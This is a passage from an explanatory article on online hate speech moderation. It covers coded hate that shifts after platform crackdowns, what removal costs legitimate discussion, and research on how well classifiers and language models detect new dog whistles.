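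Three slurs appeared in the vast majority of the hateful posts, so the study could not detect coded hate. Some of the increase in slurs may have come from people who had previously said the same things in code. The increase began shortly before the purchase, perhaps because users expected looser rules. Hickey and colleagues do not claim that a policy change caused it.

Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025. The new policy allows users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*), but it still bans slurs and Holocaust denial (Fortune, 2025). Meta also cut back its own searches for hate.

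The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, searched nearly 8 million Facebook comments on posts by members of the US Congress, using an AI system to find those that would break Meta's current rules. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 in the six months before Meta changed its speech rules to 30,000 in the six months after, and threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*.

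That rise may not mean that people wrote more hate, because the researchers could only collect comments that were still up. If Meta had been removing 77 per cent of hateful comments before the change and then stopped, the visible number would have risen from 6,900 to 30,000 with no change in what people wrote. The total number of comments may also have changed, since the first period included a presidential election and the second a new administration. It is unclear how well the AI system recognised implicit hate, and it would not have counted stereotypes that the new rules allow.

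Ynet News' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that Meta disputes the findings and says its own data show no increase in hateful conduct during 2025. Both could be right, because comments on politicians' posts are a small and unusually hostile part of Facebook, while Meta's prevalence figure covers the whole platform. Posts calling gay people mentally ill also stopped counting as violations once Meta's rules allowed them.

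Removal figures are an even worse guide, because a platform that searches less for hate will remove less of it, however much there is. Meta's removals of hateful content fell by 79 per cent after the change, according to GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes*.

A survey of users could capture implicit hate that detection software can miss, because people can recognise it when it is aimed at them. Three advocacy groups surveyed 7,000 users of Meta's platforms from communities that hate often targets, and most said they felt less safe after the January 2025 policy change, according to 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy*. But respondents may also have been reacting to news about the policy, and the survey can't measure a change in what they saw because it has no answers from before the policy changed.

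### What removal costs ordinary discussion

Removing toxic posts also takes away some legitimate discussion. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, estimated how much, using 5 million political tweets from the United States. A language model converted each tweet into 768 numbers, so that tweets with similar meanings had similar numbers. The researchers then compared the whole collection with what was left after removing toxic tweets, using the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

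$$D = \frac{1}{8}(\mu_1-\mu_2)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2) + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_1 \det\Sigma_2}}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average positions of the tweets before and after removal, $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are their spreads, and $\Sigma$ is the average of the two spreads. The first term grows when the average tweet changes, and the second grows when the range of tweets changes. About 96 per cent of the distortion came from the second term, because removal narrowed the range of what people were saying.

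Removing every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.8 took out 3 per cent of the collection. It distorted the discussion about as much as removing 4 of its 67 topics at random, which took out 6 per cent. Removing the same number of tweets at random had almost no effect. Removing the toxic tweets affected insults against politicians most, but it also heavily affected discussions of racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter.

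This probably overstates the harm done by a policy against hate speech, because a toxicity filter also removes ordinary swearing and political insults. The distance measure gives all content equal value, so the loss of a racist tweet counts as distortion too. Habibi and colleagues also deliberately leave out how people react to moderation. Some users may speak more freely once the abuse has gone, and Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that visits to the platforms covered by the German law rose by about 9 per cent relative to other sites and countries.

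Habibi and colleagues propose having a language model rewrite toxic tweets in milder words instead of deleting them, which lowers toxicity with less distortion than deletion. Müller and Schwarz (2025) also recommend this kind of softening in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*. But rewriting can leave the hateful idea in place. In one of the examples, the original tweet proposed putting Obama's gay, Black and Mexican supporters on an island together, and the rewritten version makes the same proposal with politer names for the groups. The software has turned fairly explicit hate into implicit hate, which is what displacement theory predicts users will do themselves.

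### Is coded hate less harmful?

Whether such a change is an improvement depends on how much harm a coded post does compared with an explicit one. Let $h$ be that ratio. In the invented example, people wrote 1,000 explicit posts before the crackdown and 600 explicit and 300 coded posts after it, so the harm goes from 1,000 units to $600 + 300h$. If a coded post does half as much harm, total harm falls by 25 per cent. If it does one and a half times as much, harm rises by 5 per cent, although there are fewer hateful posts. Enforcement reduces harm overall as long as

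$$h < \frac{1}{d},$$

where $d$ is the displacement rate. At a rate of 0.75, a coded post would have to do more than a third more harm than an explicit one to cancel out the benefit.

None of the studies above measured $h$ directly. The best indirect evidence comes from Germany. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that after the law, anti-refugee incidents fell by 1 per cent for each standard deviation in a municipality's number of AfD Facebook followers per person. The effect was twice as large for attacks involving several people, and surveys showed no improvement in attitudes to refugees. They conclude that the law made it harder to organise attacks online. If online hate became milder rather than rarer, the fall in incidents suggests that milder hate is less useful for organising violence. But the fall could equally have come from platforms removing posts.

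Harm to attitudes may be different, because words don't have to be slurs to change opinions. Jiménez Durán and colleagues cite Djourelova (2023), which shows that slanted language affects attitudes towards immigrants. A coded post may also reach people who would have scrolled past a slur, and ambiguous antisemitic posts on TikTok tended to get more views than explicit ones.

Coded hate may do no immediate harm to targets who don't recognise it, but when they do, it can hurt as much as a slur and be harder to report. $h$ therefore probably varies with the kind of harm and with how widely people know the code.

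### What would settle the net effect

The Facebook design could answer much of the question if researchers measured the outcome differently. The study counted the comments that Facebook later hid or deleted. People who know the current codes could instead read a random sample of everything that users on each side of the threshold wrote afterwards, including what Facebook removed. A platform could do this for its hate speech classifier without changing how it enforces its rules.

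Measuring the effect of deletion on users' later comments would require a lot of reading. Suppose 2 per cent of later comments by users just below the deletion threshold are hateful, and deletion cuts this by a tenth, to 1.8 per cent. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 73,000 labelled comments on each side of the threshold, or about 1,200 hours of work in total at 30 seconds a comment. In practice the study would need more comments, because one user's comments tend to resemble each other and the threshold doesn't fully determine which comments Facebook deletes. That is still a small amount of work for a large platform.

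This would show how much hate people near the threshold write on one platform, but studying people who post hate regularly would require a randomised trial. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, have shown that such a trial is possible. They identified 73,136 users of X in Nigeria who had engaged with hate against ethnic groups and grouped those who often mentioned one another. They randomly assigned some of the groups to be shown videos in which Nigerian celebrities promoted tolerance. Over 20 weeks, hateful posts fell by 2.5 per cent among all users assigned to the videos and by an estimated 5.5 per cent among those who received them.

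The videos had no significant effect on the more hateful half of the users. Total posting fell by 4.6 per cent, so the fall in hate may partly reflect people using X less. The software that measured hate gave high scores mostly to explicit animosity, so it could have missed a shift to coded language. However, people who only see a video have little reason to disguise their language.

A platform could therefore compare the videos with stricter removal in a randomised trial, showing the videos to one group of users and applying stricter removal to another. If coded hate rose only in the group under stricter removal, removal would be the likely cause.

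To measure harm as well, the researchers would show a sample of the posts to members of the targeted groups and to other users. They would record how threatened the members felt and whether the other users' views of the group changed. They would then weight each post by its measured effect and its number of views to see whether enforcement had reduced the harm.

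## Can detectors keep up with new codes?

Detection software has low recall on a new code because the code looks like ordinary language. Recall rises once the platform learns what the code means, but by then people may have moved on to another one. How much hate can hide in code therefore depends on how quickly platforms learn codes compared with how quickly people change them.

### The life of a code

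A code usually starts in a small group, whether or not moderation prompted it. According to Benzoni, most codes die there and a few spread to larger platforms. Eventually researchers, journalists or the people it targets recognise the code and explain it, and platforms start removing posts. Some users then give up the code, and others replace it. Wu, Kikkisetti and colleagues (Digital Hate Review, September 2026) also describe users' tendency to replace a term once a moderation system has learned to flag it.

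A code can also stop working without any enforcement. Benzoni quotes a complaint on X that the antisemitic word for processed food had become so popular that it lost its original meaning. Once outsiders also use a word, it no longer identifies insiders, so they have a reason to coin another.

Even a known code is hard to enforce against, because the word usually keeps its ordinary meaning, as "snowflake" does. Benzoni's team used about 1,000 keywords linked to antisemitism to collect posts and found that only 30 to 50 per cent of the matches were relevant. A platform that blocked such words would remove many harmless posts.

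### Disguise and readability

A code also has to make sense to its audience. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* found, with language models as the readers, that the more someone alters a message, the harder it generally becomes both to detect and to understand.

A toy model shows how the two effects interact. Suppose a code lasts $L$ days, its audience needs $A$ days to learn it, and the detector needs $D$ days. The code is useful only while the audience can read it and the detector can't catch it:

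$$\text{useful days} = \max(0,\ \min(L, D) - A).$$

If a code lasts 60 days, and its audience takes 20 days to learn it while the detector takes 30, then for 10 days the audience understands the code and the detector misses it. If the detector takes only 15 days, it learns the code before the audience does, so there is no such period.

Faster software updates alone may not be enough for detectors to keep up with new codes. Before a detector can catch a code, somebody has to notice it, work out what it means and update the system. Suppose these steps take 18, 5 and 7 days. Cutting the update to one day would still leave a delay of 24 days and a window of 4 days. To get the delay down to 15 days, the platform would also have to notice the code in 9 days instead of 18.

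The model is too simple in several ways:

- *Audiences learn gradually.* If the share of readers who understand the code rises steadily from none to all over 20 days, a code that the detector learns on day 30 gets the equivalent of 20 days of full readership. A code that it learns on day 15 still gets 5.6 days.
- *Some readers already know the code.* Forum regulars could read the invented number that mocks the Holocaust's death toll long before it surged on X. For them, $A$ is zero, so even the faster detector leaves a window of 15 days.
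- *The lifetime depends on detection.* A code that no platform acts on may last for years, and users may drop one early if they expect a crackdown.
- *Learning is rarely complete.* A detector may catch some uses of a code and miss others, especially when the word also has an innocent meaning.
- *Codes overlap.* A group that uses several codes at once always has a usable one if their windows follow closely enough.

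The model is still useful for comparing the ways of updating a detector, because each shortens a different part of the delay.

### Retraining on new examples

Classifiers seem to do worse on posts newer than their training data. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues in which macro F1 fell by more than 10 to 15 per cent on posts written long after the training data. The traditional remedy is to label new posts and retrain the classifier.

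Some of the evidence that detectors become less accurate as they age is weaker than it looks. When Ali and colleagues tested a set of older classifiers on a different collection of tweets, accuracy fell from 90 to 76 per cent. They attribute the fall to changes in language. But the second collection dates from 2016 and 2017, and the paper that introduced the classifiers appeared in 2017, so the two sets of tweets can't be far apart in age. The second collection also grouped abusive posts with hateful ones. Much of the fall probably came from different labels and different ways of choosing tweets.

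Ali and colleagues tried to make updating quicker by expanding a word list automatically. They started with 749 toxic words and used embeddings to propose others used in similar contexts. Human reviewers rejected 36 per cent of the proposals. The final list had 1,433 words, and with it the accuracy of one simple classifier rose from 79 to 85 per cent. That test also used the 2016–17 tweets, so it shows that a longer list helps but not that the method keeps up with new codes.

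They then gave the expanded list to a language model as an extra input and ran the model on 76,378 tweets from 2021 and 2022. It flagged 663 of them, and an existing moderation service flagged 678, including 598 of the same tweets. Most of the 65 tweets that only the new system flagged contained newer words. One of them read "typical sigma behavior", which mocks someone without attacking a protected characteristic. A system that learns new insults this way can easily over-flag, because new slang is not always hateful.

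Developers can also look for a classifier's mistakes before real users find them. Annotators write posts, some hateful and some harmless, that they expect the current model to misjudge. Other people check the labels, the developers retrain the model on these posts, and the annotators try to fool the new version. Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran four such rounds in *Learning from the Worst* and found that later versions were harder to trick. The method can't teach a model a code that none of the annotators has come across, so the team needs people who follow the communities where codes start.

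Retraining can also use unlabelled posts. For *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynistic one. They trained a small language model to fill in missing words in these posts, then trained it on labelled examples of radical content. The first step raised its macro F1 by 3.6 per cent on one task and 5.2 per cent on another. It helped even when the unlabelled posts came from a forum with a different ideology, so part of the gain probably came from learning the style of such forums rather than particular codes.

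### Editing the policy and adding examples

A platform that uses a general model can instead edit the policy in its prompt, and the change applies from the next post onwards. De Kock and colleagues provide the closest evidence of how much this helps. They asked seven general models whether particular words belonged to the private vocabulary of Stormfront or Incels. Some prompts contained only a definition of in-group language, while others contained the full instructions written for human experts, including the forum's name and ideology and examples of words that did and didn't count.

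The full instructions raised F1 by about 10 per cent. The best model, Llama 3.3, reached an F1 of 80.0 per cent on Incels and 64.4 on Stormfront. Incels users build many new words from the same few parts, which makes an unfamiliar word easier to recognise.

Adding recent posts that contained the word helped more when Llama 3.3 had to explain what the word meant. On Incels, 44.7 per cent of its definitions were correct when it had only the word and a general definition of in-group language, compared with 90.3 per cent when it had the full instructions and ten posts. Some of that gain came from the instructions, but ten posts are much easier to collect than a new training set.

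The examples helped less in deciding whether a word was in-group language at all. They raised recall but lowered precision, so the models also labeled more ordinary words as in-group language. On Bluesky, choosing examples that resembled the post under review made models flag many more harmless posts. Similar-looking posts encourage the model to copy an earlier decision. Posts that contain the same unfamiliar word may be safer examples because they show how people use it.

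Both methods shorten only the last part of the delay, because someone has to know a code exists before anyone can add it to a policy or look up posts that contain it.

### Searching for codes that nobody has listed

Recognising a known code is easier than finding an unknown one, and research has moved from the first task to the second. *Silent Signals* (Kruk and colleagues, June 2024) tested four language models on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The models had to detect whether a sentence contained one, identify it and define it. The best F1 scores on the three tasks were 88.3, 76.0 and 73.5 per cent. Crowd workers scored 64.8, 33.6 and 29.7, even though they could choose the term and its definition from a list. The models often detected a dog whistle but picked out a provocative phrase that wasn't the code.

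The models couldn't reliably explain dog whistles unaided, so Kruk and colleagues told a model the term and its coded meaning, then had it sort ten sentences into coded and innocent uses. GPT-4 did best, particularly when they asked the same question several times and kept only the consistent answers. They used this method to build a collection of 16,550 coded examples, including those from Congress. The method works only for terms already in their glossary.

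*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, December 2024) sets the harder task. Its benchmark, FETCH, gives a system a collection of posts and a fifth of the dog whistles that appear in it, and the system has to find the rest. The three collections are about 16,000 Reddit posts from *Silent Signals*, each containing a dog whistle; 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right; and 7 million tweets, of which a million contain a known dog whistle.

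Their own system, EarShot, works in three steps:

1. It converts every post into an embedding.
2. For each post with a known dog whistle, it finds the post with the closest meaning.
3. It either asks a language model to list the dog whistles in those neighbouring posts, or uses a classifier to keep the suspicious ones and extracts their keywords.

They scored the results with $F_{0.5}$, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision because people have to check each suggestion:

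$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{0.25 \times \text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

The table shows the best version of EarShot on each collection, with the best older method for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Collection | Older method, $F_{0.5}$ | EarShot, $F_{0.5}$ | EarShot, precision | EarShot, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.9 | 23.3 | 20.3 | 56.3 |
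| Gab | 1.9 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 1.7 |
| Twitter | 2.5 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

On Twitter, EarShot had a recall of 1.5 per cent, which means it found about two of the dog whistles. Another version found 60 per cent of them, but fewer than one in a hundred of its suggestions was right, so a person would have had to check roughly 9,000 suggestions to find about 80 dog whistles. The test was also easier than real use, because one in seven of the test tweets contained a dog whistle and the real share is far lower.

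EarShot was worst at finding recent codes and phrases with many ordinary uses, and usually returned older, better-known terms. On Gab, it mostly found open slurs. It picked out suspicious posts there with the fourth-round classifier from *Learning from the Worst*, so training on deliberately difficult examples had not made that classifier good at spotting codes. Sasse and colleagues also blame their own cautious settings.

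However, the scores are an imperfect measure of discovery. FETCH counts a suggestion as correct only if it appears in an existing glossary, so a system that found a new dog whistle would be penalized. The glossary was also public before the test, so the language models may have trained on it, which could have raised their scores. The models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, and today's larger models would probably do better.

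Later work has mostly aimed to help people search, not to replace them. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tool that gathers posts containing known antisemitic expressions and picks out the most representative phrases in each. It discards phrases that are ungrammatical or already on record, leaving the rest as candidates for a human monitor to examine. Two of the same researchers worked on the 2026 article in Digital Hate Review, which proposes a discovery tool that presents new vocabulary for researchers and practitioners to judge. The article also cites a study of 304 newspaper comments that equated Israel's actions with Nazism, only one of them explicitly. Even a complete list of terms would miss many such comments, since irony and analogy don't need a special vocabulary.

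Work by Franzese and colleagues, published in November 2026, gives a reason to keep people involved. They looked for everyday words that had gained a hateful sense while keeping their ordinary one, starting with 21,263 entries from existing lists of abusive words. Several filters reduced these to 522. Two of Google's Gemini 3 models then judged each word twice, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once as a modern one. Words judged hateful in only one role counted as having changed.

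The answers were unstable. Two runs of the same model shared about 20 per cent of the words they selected, and runs of different models shared only about 5 per cent. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times and kept the 23 words that both models had selected at least once. They then removed four by hand, and the remaining 19 included all five words they had chosen beforehand as clear examples, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". Combining many runs evidently works better than using one, but every candidate came from an existing list, so the method can't find a code that no list contains.

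### What general models change

A word list matches strings, so it can't catch a new term until someone adds it. A general model processes the whole post. If a post uses an unfamiliar name for a group and accuses it of secretly running the banks, the model may recognise the conspiracy theory from the rest of the sentence. It could therefore detect posts like this with almost no delay.

Detecting a new code is much harder when the rest of the sentence is harmless. Benzoni argues that filters based on embeddings fail on words such as the antisemitic term for processed food, because posts that use it resemble ordinary posts about food and health. He doesn't test this. A large general model may do better than a filter that only compares embeddings, but it would have to know the word already.

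A model won't know a code that appeared after its training data ended unless the platform describes the code in the prompt or lets the model look it up. Models can also have gaps in their knowledge of older codes. De Kock and colleagues point out that developers usually remove toxic text from training data, which may weaken a model's grasp of extremist slang. In one of their examples, Llama 3.3 translated a post about suicide and mass murder as one about romance and emotional distress.

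More recent models still differ in how they handle coded language. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several on coded Chinese online reviews, which contain complaints rather than hate. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1, Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest recall, and a small Qwen model the highest precision. A platform that sends flagged posts to experts might prefer high recall, while one that deletes posts automatically would need high precision.

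Codes also move beyond words. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how banning terms contributes to a cycle in which users turn to images and sound. The meaning of the images changes too, so a collection of labelled pictures goes out of date just as a word list does. Multimodal models can at least process the pictures, but their training cutoff limits their knowledge of visual codes too.

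Published tests show little about how fast any of these systems learn. Iftikhar and Ayyasamy reviewed 56 studies from 2017 to 2025 and found that only 30.4 per cent fully addressed implicit hate, according to Vergani's *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026). The reviewers suggest more research on models that draw on outside knowledge.

Researchers could measure how long a detector takes to catch new codes by replaying their spread. They would choose codes that appeared after the model's training data ended, find the earliest hostile uses in an archive of posts, and run the posts through the model in date order, giving it only the policy text and examples that existed on each date. The detector's delay would be the number of days until it caught half of the hostile uses while flagging no more than one in a hundred innocent uses of the same word. Quizzing ordinary users regularly as a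 new code spreads would show how quickly an audience learns it. These two measurements would replace the toy model's invented 20 and 30 days. Repeating the replay with each way of updating the detector would show which shortens the delay most.

People who know the communities would still have to decide what the new words mean and prevent mistakes that a discovery tool can make on its own. Sasse and colleagues warn that such a tool could expose coded language that protects activists or marginalised groups, or flag the ordinary speech of minorities as suspicious, and recommend human review.

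The expert work looks manageable if software first narrows the search. For each of the two forums de Kock and colleagues studied, a sociologist who studies such groups reviewed 3,050 candidate words, each with ten examples of its use. At an assumed two minutes a word, that is about 100 hours for a forum's full list, and later updates would cover only new words. The experts judged 1,401 of the Incels words and 399 of the Stormfront words to be in-group language.

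The best time to do this work is before a word reaches a large platform. Benzoni recommends watching for old forum terms whose use suddenly surges elsewhere. If experts have already explained a term, the platform can have the policy text and examples ready when the surge begins. Some codes spend years on fringe forums, so a platform that monitors those forums has time to prepare.
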